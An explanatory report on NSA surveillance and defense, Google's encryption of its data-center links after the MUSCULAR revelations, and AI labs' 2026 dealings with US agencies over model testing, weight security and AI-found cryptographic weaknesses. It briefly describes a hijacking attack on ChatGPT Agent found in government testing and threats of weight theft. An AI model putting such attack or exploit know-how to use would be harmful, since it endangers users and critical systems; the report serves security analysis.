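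The agency's work on the BIOS, the software that starts a computer, raises the same difficulty. If a report in the German magazine Der Spiegel was right, the NSA was inserting back doors into the BIOS while urging manufacturers, through the Enduring Security Framework, to secure it. Leopold notes that the magazine cited Snowden's documents. Two weeks before the report, Debora Plunkett, who ran the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate, had gone on American television and accused another country of doing the same. The back doors would not prove that the NSA held back flaws from the manufacturers, since it could have used methods that the fixes did not touch. But they would show that it risked losing access to computers if the fixes worked too well.

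### What people warned of in 2010

The day after the Washington Post reported Google's approach to the NSA, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that the agency had "a history of secretly exploiting vulnerabilities, rather than fixing them." It argued that if companies needed the government's help, a civilian agency should provide it. A few days later, German (2010), the ACLU's policy counsel, disputed the NSA's claim that information assurance was one of its core missions in *Cybersecurity is Not Your Gig, NSA!* He wrote that the agency listed that mission first on its website, but that the executive order setting out its powers hardly supported the claim. He called the NSA "an intelligence agency, plain and simple". But a civilian agency would have had much less of the knowledge that Google was looking for.

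In *Google (and Lauren) Meet NSA* (2010), the Privacy Forum writer Lauren Weinstein thought Google was right to cooperate, on two conditions. The NSA should have no access to users' data, and Google should publish at least the outlines of what it shared, because silence would feed rumors. He was confident that Google would not willingly risk its users' trust, but he compared working with the agency to "dancing with Godzilla", which takes careful planning to avoid being stepped on.

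The ACLU judged the NSA's habits correctly, and Weinstein's conditions were sensible. But both were concerned with what Google might give the agency, willingly or under compulsion. The tap collected data without any request to Google. An agreement that met all of Weinstein's conditions would have restrained the people working with Google, but it would not have affected collection at GCHQ's cable site.

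### Splitting the NSA, or merging it

The President's Review Group proposed a larger remedy in December 2013. The NSA would concentrate on foreign intelligence, and the Information Assurance Directorate would become a separate agency inside the Defense Department that no longer reported to intelligence officials. The panel would have preferred to move the directorate to the Department of Homeland Security, but expected Congress to resist. Besides the conflict over patches, the panel gave two reasons for the split. Defenders tend to lose influence because, unlike spies, they rarely bring their bosses dramatic successes. Experts outside government had also told the panel that they did not trust the NSA's commitment to defense.

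If a separate agency had handled cyber defense, its staff could have told Google to encrypt its links without depriving their own employer of a source. The NSA's collectors would not have seen Google's files unless the new agency passed them on. Separating defense from collection would not have stopped the tapping, which did not depend on the defenders. It would also have separated the defenders from the intelligence on foreign hackers that made the NSA worth asking for help.

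The panel recognized this drawback. It wrote that people learn to defend systems by breaking into them and vice versa, and that such collaboration "could and must occur" even between separate organizations. Whether the split was a good idea depends largely on how much the two organizations would still share. Agencies tend to guard their secrets from each other, so the panel was probably too optimistic, but it was right that the existing arrangement had already lost the NSA the trust of the people it was supposed to help.

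Obama did not adopt the proposal. *White House to keep NSA, cyber oversight together* (2013) reported that, before the panel's report was published, his administration had decided to keep one officer in charge of both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. The panel had wanted to split those jobs too.

In February 2016 the NSA instead merged the operational parts of its spying and defensive directorates into a single Directorate of Operations, under a plan called NSA21. The agency announced the new directorate without explaining the merger, and said that both core missions "remain unchanged" (NSA, 2016). The case for merging was that people who hack foreign networks could then more easily share what they learn with the people who protect American ones. Adam Schiff, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued that in computer security the line between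 the two missions had almost disappeared, because a flaw to patch at home is often "a potential collection opportunity abroad".

Schiff's point had also led the panel to recommend a split. If one flaw can be used for both defense and spying, a single organization can weigh the two quickly and with full information, but the danger is that the larger side will usually win. According to the Washington Post article quoted in emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President’s Review Group Recommendation* (2016), the defensive directorate had about 3,000 people and the spying side about eight times as many. Some of the directorate's supporters feared that companies would stop working with it if it appeared to be part of the spying operation. CyberScoop's *NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense* reported that Curtis Dukes, the directorate's last chief,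 assured reporters that his staff would keep working with private partners and that "the mission will continue".

The arrangement lasted about three years. On July 23, 2019, the NSA announced a new Cybersecurity Directorate under Anne Neuberger, which began work that October. A former defense official told Breaking Defense that the new directorate was "more a restoration of an older model" than a transformation. An official who had criticized the merger said the old directorate had been the NSA's main link to industry, "especially to Silicon Valley".

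But the new directorate stayed inside the NSA, which was not the separation the panel had wanted. NSA's *Strengthening the Front Line* (2019) said it "unifies NSA's foreign intelligence and cyberdefense missions". The directorate gave the defenders their own chief and a public face while keeping them close to what the spies knew. That made it more useful to a company in Google's position, but the NSA's director still had to choose between fixing a weakness and using it.

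In September 2026 the agency began reorganizing again. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported that centers for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence would replace the directorates, and that a former official expected them to be fully working by January. Current and former officials told him they considered the 2016 merger a failure that had made the bureaucracy more confusing. Otto (2026), in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*, reported that Paul Nakasone, who created the 2019 directorate and now sits on OpenAI's board, called the overhaul "probably necessary".

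The agency's elite hackers are expected to join the global intelligence center, so attack and defense will again be in different units under one director. The plan's main purpose is to get intelligence to military users faster. Matishak found that the future of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the NSA's office for working with private companies, was still unclear.

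## How did Google respond, and did it stop working with the NSA?

Google responded angrily in public to the Washington Post's story and sped up encryption work it had approved before the leaks. It also joined other technology companies in lobbying for new surveillance laws. But it did not break with the NSA altogether. In June 2014 Google's security chief said he was still willing to help the government with defense, though not with spying.

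### What Google and its engineers said

Google responded cautiously at first, saying that the reported interception "troubled" it and that it had not known about any such tapping, according to Engadget's *NSA reportedly tapped into Google, Yahoo data centers worldwide* (2013). Drummond then issued a much angrier statement, carried by DW, saying that Google did not give any government access to its systems and was "outraged at the lengths to which the government seems to have gone".

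Google had reassured its users in June, when the first reports about PRISM appeared. *What the ...?* (Page and Drummond, 2013), a post co-written by Larry Page, then chief executive, said that the US government had no "direct access" or "back door" to the information stored in Google's data centers. The tap doesn't contradict this, because it copied data moving between data centers. But readers were mistaken if they took the post to mean that the NSA could get Google's data only by asking for it.

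Eric Schmidt, who had exchanged friendly emails with General Alexander the year before, said the tapping was "really outrageous" if the reports were true. *Google's Schmidt Expresses Anger Over NSA Spying Allegations* (Weiss, 2013) reported that Google had complained to the NSA, President Obama and members of Congress. Schmidt also said that the NSA's collection of Americans' phone records was "perhaps illegal". The NSA replied that it followed the applicable laws in everything it did.

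Two of Google's security engineers were blunter, and both said they were speaking for themselves. Brandon Downey had spent ten years defending Google against criminal gangs, worms and floods of hostile traffic. In a post that The Independent quoted, he swore at the NSA and compared himself to a hobbit in *The Lord of the Rings* who comes home from war to find the agency wrecking the Shire. According to The Desk, he thought Snowden deserved a pardon.

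Mike Hearn, the engineer who had recognized his own system's traffic on an NSA slide, made a more substantial argument, which Techdirt's *Pissed Off Google Security Guys Issue FU To NSA* (2013) quoted at length. Hearn's team had designed the system to keep criminals out of people's accounts. If the state wanted access, it was supposed to use the warrant system, with its skeptical judges, rules of evidence and chances to appeal. Hearn thought centuries of experience had made the warrant system a good balance between restraining the state and controlling crime. The NSA and GCHQ had bypassed both the security system and the judges. iTnews' *Google blocks NSA by encrypting data on fibre links* noted that one slide showed a database recording a user's login.

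Hearn also wrote that bypassing the warrant system was illegal. That was too simple, because neither American nor British law required a judge to approve the tap, but the lack of such a requirement supports his main complaint. He expected that nobody at either agency would ever answer for the tap in court, and concluded that engineers would have to build more secure software instead. Techdirt wanted Google to sue the government as well, but Google put its effort into encryption and lobbying.

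Google had commercial reasons to be seen doing so. *NSA Bombshell Shocks Former Spooks* (Harris, Shactman and Hudson, 2013) reported a forecast that the news could cost American technology companies up to $35 billion in foreign business over three years. That forecast helps explain why former intelligence officials were alarmed too. The article's headline quoted the question "Why in the world would we burn Google?"

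### Encrypting the links

Google had announced its plan to encrypt the links almost eight weeks before the Post's story. The Japan Times' *Google races to keep out government spies* (2013) reported on September 7 that the company had approved the project in 2012, before Snowden's leaks, and accelerated it in June 2013, when the resulting PRISM reports threatened its reputation.

Eric Grosse, Google's head of security engineering, described the work to reporters. Alexander had thanked Brin for Grosse's help in December 2011, but Grosse now spoke of "an arms race" in which government agencies were "among the most skilled players", according to Reason's *Google Encrypts Data Streams in Slap at NSA*.

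In early November, Hearn wrote that all the traffic shown in the slides was now encrypted and that the NSA and GCHQ's work on understanding it was "ruined". That traffic was only part of what Google moved between its data centers. On March 20, 2014, Google announced that it encrypted every Gmail message while moving it internally, including between data centers. Lidzborski (2014), in *Staying at the forefront of email security and reliability*, wrote that the company had made this "a top priority after last summer's revelations". From that day, Gmail also always used an encrypted connection for users, which had previously been only the default.

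Google later published details of ALTS, the system it uses to protect traffic between its own programs. Google's *Application Layer Transport Security* (2017) dates the start of development to 2007, two years before the British access point opened. ALTS can either encrypt a message or leave it readable and only add a code that reveals tampering. Google may at first have used ALTS mainly to check which program was calling and whether anyone had altered the message, which would explain why the agencies could still read Google's traffic in 2013. The NSA's label for its sample, "internal server-to-server authentication", fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

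Encryption also takes computing power. By 2017 Google's programs were sending each other around ten billion requests a second. At that time ALTS used only the tamper check by default inside a building, but switched to full encryption whenever traffic left a site that Google controlled, such as on the links between data centers (Google, 2017).

In 2013, EFF suggested that companies might also need to encrypt traffic between devices inside a data center, in case someone attacked the switches and routers there. According to Google's *Encryption in transit*, last updated in April 2025, ALTS now encrypts all its traffic by default, within data centers as well as between them. Some network cards do the encrypting, which frees the main processors for other work. The description doesn't cover the separate, very fast links between AI chips inside Google's supercomputers.

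### What happens to a message

Take the email from the woman in Ohio again, which Google stores in Iowa and copies to Finland. In simplified form, the 2017 version of ALTS would protect the copy like this:

1. Google's scheduling software gives the mail program in Iowa a private key and a certificate that states the program's identity. The program in Finland gets its own pair. Google replaces these about every two days.
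2. The two programs exchange certificates over the cable. Each checks that the other's certificate is genuine and that Google has not canceled it.
3. Each program combines its own private key with the public key in the other's certificate. Both arrive at the same secret and use it to make a session key, which never crosses the cable.
4. The program in Iowa encrypts the email with the session key, adds a tamper check and sends it.
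5. The program in Finland checks the message and decrypts it with its own copy of the session key.

The third step uses a method called Diffie-Hellman. A small example shows how two parties can agree on a secret while someone is listening. Suppose everybody knows the numbers 5 and 23. Iowa's private key is 7, and Finland's is 3. Each raises 5 to the power of its private key, divides by 23 and publishes the remainder:

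- Iowa: 5⁷ = 78,125, remainder 17
- Finland: 5³ = 125, remainder 10

Each then raises the other's published number to the power of its own private key and again takes the remainder:

- Iowa: 10⁷ = 10,000,000, remainder 14
- Finland: 17³ = 4,913, remainder 14

Both now have the number 14. Someone tapping the cable has seen 5, 23, 17 and 10, and would need one of the private keys to get 14. With numbers this small, they could find a key by trying every possibility. Google uses a version based on elliptic curves, with numbers far too large to search that way.

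The session key is equally hard to guess. It has 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

GCHQ could still copy the traffic and keep it for a few days. But the NSA's selectors would no longer work, because the woman's email address would not appear in readable form. The filters that discarded unwanted traffic and the tools that decoded Google's formats would fail for the same reason. A cable operator under a secret order to cooperate could not hand over the keys, because they are on computers in Google's buildings. Link encryption therefore deals with the problem Schneier had identified, that Google could not trust the companies that carried its data.

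An agency could also store encrypted traffic and hope to get a key later. Google limits the damage by changing keys often, so a stolen key decrypts only the traffic from the period when it was in use. A future quantum computer might be able to work out the private keys from the public ones, so Google now combines the elliptic-curve method with a second method designed to withstand quantum computers.

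### What link encryption cannot stop

Link encryption has no effect on legal orders, because Google has the email in readable form at both ends and must hand it over if a valid order requires it. PRISM could therefore continue as before. Dark Reading's *NSA Fallout* (2013) explained that the encryption project was only meant to resist secret eavesdropping, not legal orders.

Encryption also does little against someone who controls a computer at either end of the connection. The Aurora intruders worked from inside the network, where they could have read files after decryption. Google acknowledges in its 2017 paper that an attacker who stole a program's private key could pose as other Google programs when communicating with it. The company accepted this risk because the design lets programs reconnect quickly.

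An employee with permission to read the data poses a similar problem. Google gives its staff certificates that expire after 20 hours, which limits how long a thief could use one but doesn't stop employees from misusing their own.

Finally, a tap still reveals traffic patterns. ALTS did not hide which internal services were communicating, and anyone tapping the cable can see how much data passes and when. An agency might notice, for example, that Google was moving a large amount of mail from Iowa to Finland, but it could not tell whose mail it was. These patterns are much less useful than the mail itself, though they may help an agency choose which computers to attack.

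Snowden's documents date from before Google finished its encryption work, so they don't show how much that work reduced MUSCULAR's collection. If the encryption worked as designed, the NSA would have had to get Google's data through legal orders that the company could see, or by breaking into particular computers. Both take more effort per target than searching everything on a cable. The Benton Institute's *Internet Giants Erect Barriers to Spy Agencies*, a summary of a June 2014 New York Times report, described the companies' aim as making surveillance "far more difficult -- and far more expensive".

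### The campaign for new laws

The day after the Post's story, Google joined AOL, Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and Yahoo in a letter to senior members of Congress. Weiss reported that in the letter the companies supported the USA FREEDOM Act, then a bill, and called for better oversight of surveillance.

On December 9, 2013, the six companies, together with LinkedIn and Twitter, launched a broader campaign called Reform Government Surveillance. They wrote an open letter to Obama and Congress, reproduced in Microsoft's *Tech Company Coalition Supports Global Surveillance Principles* (2013). It argued that in many countries the balance had "tipped too far in favor of the state". Page's accompanying statement objected to "the apparent wholesale collection of data, in secret and without independent oversight". The companies ran full-page advertisements in five newspapers and political publications,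 according to Boing Boing's *Tech giants call for global surveillance law reform* (2013), and set out five principles:

1. Governments should have limited authority to collect users' information.
2. Surveillance should be subject to oversight and accountability.
3. Governments should be transparent about their demands.
4. Information should flow freely across borders.
5. Governments should avoid conflicts between their laws.

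The first two bear directly on MUSCULAR. The companies wanted governments to stop collecting internet communications in bulk and to let independent courts review surveillance requests, according to Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Internet Company Principles on Global Government Surveillance Reform* (2013). (The initiative promotes free expression and privacy, and Google is a member.)

The campaign's main early success was the USA FREEDOM Act, which the Senate passed 67 to 32 on June 2, 2015, according to New America's *Senate Made History Today with Final Passage of USA FREEDOM Act* (2015). In Reform Government Surveillance's *Statement of RGS Surveillance on Senate Passage of the USA Freedom Act* (2015), the coalition praised the law's "significant progress." In the ACLU's *Senate Passes USA Freedom Act*, deputy legal director Jameel Jaffer called the law the most important surveillance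 reform since 1978 but warned against mistaking it for comprehensive reform. The law did not restrict taps on foreign cables, so encryption did more than the campaign to protect Google's links, and Google could encrypt them without waiting for Congress.

The coalition was still active twelve years later. Reform Government Surveillance's *RGS Recommendations for 2025 FISA Reauthorization* (2025) welcomed several changes that Congress had made in 2024. One was a permanent ban on "about" collection, in which the NSA gathered messages that merely mentioned a target's selector. The coalition also asked Congress to:

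- let the widened definition of companies that must assist with Section 702 surveillance expire
- cut the time the government may keep Section 702 data from five years to three
- let companies publish more precise figures on the national security orders they receive

Most of its requests concern surveillance that companies know about. The request that comes closest to addressing collection abroad is for Congress to write into law the limits on signals intelligence in President Biden's 2022 order. That would make the limits harder for a later president to remove, but a tap like MUSCULAR still wouldn't need a court's approval.

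In *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*, written for EFF, Guariglia (2026) objected to attaching the renewal of the expired Section 702 to a bill that Congress can hardly refuse to pass. Doing so would leave less room to debate changes such as those the coalition wants.

### Working with the NSA after 2013

The clearest evidence of Google's position after the leaks is an interview Grosse gave the New York Times in June 2014. NDTV's reprint, *Internet giants erect barriers to thwart spy agencies*, reports that he was still willing to help the government with purely defensive work, but that he called signals interception "totally off the table". He added that he had no hard feelings, but that his job was to make the NSA's job hard.

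Grosse's distinction matched the NSA's own division between information assurance and signals intelligence. It was a reasonable distinction for a company to make, but while he could decide what Google's engineers worked on, he could not stop the NSA from using what it learned from them to spy. His remarks show only that he was willing to cooperate, since he did not describe any particular project.

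Robert Litt, the top lawyer for the director of national intelligence, called it "an unquestionable loss for our nation" that companies were becoming less willing to cooperate "legally and voluntarily", The Internet Patrol reported. Litt had an interest in making the loss sound serious, but his complaint would make little sense if companies had previously given the agencies only what the law required. Google also changed its privacy policy so that it could tell users when a government had asked for their data, according to ITPro's *Leaked emails show NSA's close ties with Google*.

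The Enduring Security Framework continued after the leaks, and the NSA later set up its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, but this doesn't show that Google takes part in either. The best evidence of Google's role in the framework is still the emails from 2011 and 2012, which predate the leaks.

Google probably continued some defensive work with the NSA. Grosse was open to it, and the agency still had intelligence on foreign hackers to offer. It is unclear how much they shared after 2013, and under what terms.

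### Google's own intelligence teams

Google has also become better at investigating attackers itself. In 2010 it knew very little about the history of the Aurora group. It now has a Threat Analysis Group, which tracks government-backed hackers, and Project Zero, a team it created in 2014 to find unknown flaws in widely used software. In 2022 it bought Mandiant, the security company that had shared information with the government after Aurora.

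These teams can partly replace what Google wanted from the NSA. Sandra Joyce, a Google vice president, argued that private companies run the infrastructure that attackers abuse, which gives them a "unique vantage point" that government agencies sometimes lack (Briefly's *Google launches threat disruption unit, stops short of calling it 'offensive'*). She is right about attacks that pass through Google's services or reach its customers. Google can compare traces from many victims, much as Symantec did when it studied the Elderwood group. But it cannot match what the NSA learns by spying on the attackers.

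Google's disruption unit, which Joyce was describing, is a step toward more active defense. It looks for chances to shut down attackers' operations before they reach their targets, according to The National CIO Review's *Can the Private Sector Go on Cyber Offense?*. US law still bars companies from striking back at attackers' networks, so entering a server as Google reportedly did in Taiwan would remain legally risky. The government therefore still has tools that Google does not. Congress allocated $1 billion to offensive cyber operations in 2025, but the law did not authorize companies to take part, according to Digital Watch's *Disruption unit planned by Google to boost proactive cyber defence*.

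Google's security teams can also disrupt government operations. In 2021, Technology Review published a report headed *Google's top security teams unilaterally shut down a counterterrorism operation*. Discussing the report on the Linux news site LWN, one reader argued that people should fix security flaws no matter who is exploiting them, because criminals are just as likely to use them. Google's teams are freer to follow that principle than the NSA's defenders are, because fixing a flaw does not deprive Google of a source of foreign intelligence.

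## How far do AI labs depend on home agencies in 2026?

The leading AI labs run their own security, but they look to home agencies for intelligence on foreign spies and for classified tests of their models' hacking ability. The agencies also need the labs. The NSA wants the labs' models for its own work, and in 2026 the labs told it about weaknesses their models had found in widely used encryption. American labs' participation is officially voluntary, but that fall three of them reportedly paused their AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request.

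### Attackers that a lab cannot stop alone

A lab's most valuable files are its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for its training, and can try to remove the limits the lab put on its use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur and colleagues at the research institute RAND, is a widely used guide to protecting weights. It describes five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker a lab at that level could probably stop.

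| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

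The RAND researchers judged that nobody could yet reach the fifth level, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Reaching the fourth might also take such help.

A lab can do a good deal by itself to protect its model weights, such as keeping them on few machines and limiting how fast data can leave those machines. If the weights fill 2 terabytes and the lab blocks any transfer of more than 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who stays under the limit would need 200 days to get them all out. But a state can also recruit an employee, tamper with equipment before delivery, or use security flaws that nobody else has found. Intelligence agencies know much more about such operations than a company does, partly because they carry them out.

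In the versions of their safety frameworks discussed here, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not promise to keep out a leading state that is determined to get in. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, its policy covered criminals, corporate spies and most other attackers, but excluded states that target the company with new methods of attack. Its revised policy of February 2026 cited RAND's view that the fifth of RAND's security levels would probably require government help. Google's framework of September 2025 recommends the fourth level for models that could largely automate AI research. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lists measures such as restricted access and outside audits.

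The RAND scale ranks attackers by capability, regardless of nationality, so the NSA belongs at the top along with China's services. A lab that cannot keep out the best foreign agency also has no technical assurance that it can keep out its own government.

It is hard to tell from public sources how often states try to steal weights. *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* (Urwin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had joined forces after accusing Chinese startups of illegally "distilling" their models, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. This is weak evidence of a threat from state hackers, because the accused are companies and distillation requires only questioning the model, not breaking in and taking the weights. US intelligence officials do fear that China could steal the labs' research on encryption, according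 to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article based on conversations in Washington and San Francisco.

### What the labs get

Some of the government's help with testing comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to their major new models before and after release. The companies receive its findings in return.

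In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could have controlled the computer it was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The testing was useful, but a good private firm might also have found the flaws, so this doesn't show that OpenAI needed a government to do the testing.

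CAISI works with intelligence agencies but is not one itself. The NSA joined a task force that the institute set up in November 2024 to test AI models for national security risks. VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the top models for dangerous abilities. CAISI's record suggests that this claim is too strong for testing in general, but it may be right for hacking and code-breaking, where the NSA can compare a model with its own classified methods.

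Much less is public about what the NSA tells AI labs about foreign hackers. Its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center now has a Super Intelligence Security Center, according to the menu on the NSA website. (The Trump administration's recent statements use "super intelligence" to mean advanced AI.) The name suggests an office that shares such intelligence with the labs, but it does not show how much reaches them or whether it has stopped an attack.

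### The order of June 2, 2026

The NSA's formal role in testing comes from the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2. It gave the agencies 60 days to set up a process that works roughly like this:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the head of CISA and others.
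2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on meets that threshold.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as hospitals, banks and utilities.

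For example, a lab that planned to give its first partners a covered model on October 31 could give the government access on October 1. The 30 days end at that limited release, so the public might not get the model until much later.

Every step is optional for the developer. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a mandatory license or approval for developing or releasing a model. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, called the order "voluntary in form" but noted that it sets up lasting procedures, including the classified tests and the review period before release. A later government that wanted to make the review compulsory would already have much of what it needed, but it would still need the legal authority.

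The order also calls for rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure to protect the models that developers share. It leaves their content to a framework that the administration finalized in August, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

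The rules on use matter most here, given the NSA's two missions. Under the order's text, those rules could either forbid or allow the agency to use what it learns during a test for spying. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government in court, so a lab that wanted a binding limit would need a separate contract or some other law.

Another part of the order set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, led by the Treasury Department in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws so that participants don't interfere with one another, checks the flaws they find, and helps decide which to patch first. It would help developers handle the large number of flaws their models can now find. If the NSA sees the reports,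 it would learn of some flaws before anyone has fixed them.

In September the administration kept to the voluntary approach. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a four-point plan centered on independent audits and internal controls, and that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

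### What the NSA wants from the labs

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in Bethesda, Maryland, in August 2026, "We want access to all the models." He said there were "a lot of conversations" going on with the companies that build the leading models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* noted that he did not name the companies or list the models the agency was using. He also did not say whether any developer had given the agency access to an unreleased system. His remarks are good evidence that the NSA wants access to all the models, but they do not establish how much access it has.

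The word "access" could also cover several arrangements, as Defense One pointed out:

- The NSA could use a model through a service that the company controls. The company would keep the weights, and it could cut the agency off.
- The NSA could run a version inside a government environment. The company would then probably see much less of what the agency did with it, and would have to rely on the government to protect the weights if they were stored there.
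- The NSA could receive a model in order to test the security of classified networks.

Early access under the June order has a different stated purpose, which is to judge the model. In practice the purposes are hard to separate, because someone who spends 30 days measuring how well a model breaks into computers also learns how to use it for that.

The best-documented case is Anthropic's Mythos, which the company at first withheld from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Current and former officials told The New York Times, in reporting summarized by Defense One, that the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally. The agency was using it to test the defenses of US military networks and evaluating how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

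The first use is protective, and the second would help the NSA spy on or attack those countries. But the officials described an evaluation, and nothing in the account shows that the NSA has used Mythos to break into a foreign network. The work went ahead under special arrangements with Anthropic, even though the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over limits on military use.

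This kind of access also makes the agency dependent on the lab. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost the use of Mythos 5 during a dispute between Anthropic and the administration over export controls. The agency had come to use a tool that it could lose because of decisions made outside the agency. Government policy caused this interruption, so it doesn't show that Anthropic would cut off the NSA on its own initiative. A separate White House directive in June told defense and intelligence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry and to buy from several suppliers so that they would not depend on any one company.

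### The pause in encryption research

The labs' most sensitive known contribution in 2026 was information about encryption. Over the summer and fall, their models became much better at the mathematics that protects communications, and the labs began reporting what they found to the government.

At first Anthropic published such work. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks its researchers found using a version of Mythos. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk.

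Later discoveries did concern encryption in use. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI they were making much faster progress than expected toward breaking it. They had not succeeded, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. VandeHei was unsure whether all of them did.

A Reuters report from the same day, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), quotes two unnamed people who said all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said Google had halted its own in November. The NSA, Google and Anthropic did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI would not comment beyond a public statement. The claim that Google stopped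 rests on anonymous sources, though they gave a month and the company did not deny it.

On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced in a joint statement on the NSA's website that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography currently in use. They did not consider this an "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged operators of the government's classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, the newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA's guidance also told them to find and remove several older methods, including some that protect ordinary websites. Google and seven other companies backed the government's call that day, according to Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption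 Threat*.

Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic explained their part in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). According to the statement, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and "have always existed", but they do not affect the new post-quantum standards. The companies had reported them promptly to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

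The joint statement does not mention a pause. It defends the companies' testing as "best practice in cryptography", because people should trust a system only after it has survived repeated attempts to break it. It also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests that at least one of the companies may have been reluctant to stop. The next day, however, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work is done and "who sees what when".

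### Was the pause a good idea?

VandeHei called the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking". The case for it is that an attack on encryption cannot be stolen if nobody has developed it. Such an attack would be useful to anyone who stole it, and by RAND's standards the labs probably could not keep out a determined state. Organizations also need time to replace vulnerable encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing it in their own systems only in the first half of 2027, and in the most critical ones earlier.

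The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The joint statement supports his argument, since two companies independently found weaknesses within a few months, and a third could presumably do the same. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates hold for cryptography, the pause used up about two-thirds of the lead.

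A short pause to let defenders catch up therefore seems reasonable, but an open-ended one would mostly hold back the people who report what they find. The value of a pause depends largely on whether the government uses the time to tell defenders which methods to replace first. The December announcements urged everyone to upgrade but did not name the weaknesses.

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, a blog post on the episode, Soghoian (2026) also asked whether the NSA had already known about the weaknesses. That is possible, since the weaknesses had always been there and the agency employs many of the world's best code-breakers, but nobody has produced evidence that it did. Soghoian wanted NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, to speak for the government on the subject instead of the NSA.

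### From request to requirement

The NSA may want more than a pause. Reuters' sources said the agency had sent the companies proposed rules that would require US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and limit what commercial users could do with AI in this area. They also said it was considering requiring a first look at any significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

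A first look would give the NSA's defenders early warning, but its code-breakers would also learn of a weakness before anyone had fixed it. A clearance rule would be hard on the labs' many foreign researchers. One of the sources said the government could classify some of these researchers' own work and then forbid them to read it. Reuters wrote that such a rule would be the strictest US limit on cryptography since the 1990s, when officials tried and eventually failed to control the use and export of strong encryption programs.

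According to VandeHei, the NSA already examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". He names neither the models nor his sources, so the claim needs more support than he gives it. It also seems to conflict with the June order, whose section on testing does not authorize mandatory approval. The claim could still be true if the government asked and the companies agreed. A lab has strong reasons to agree if it sells to federal agencies and the government can restrict its exports.

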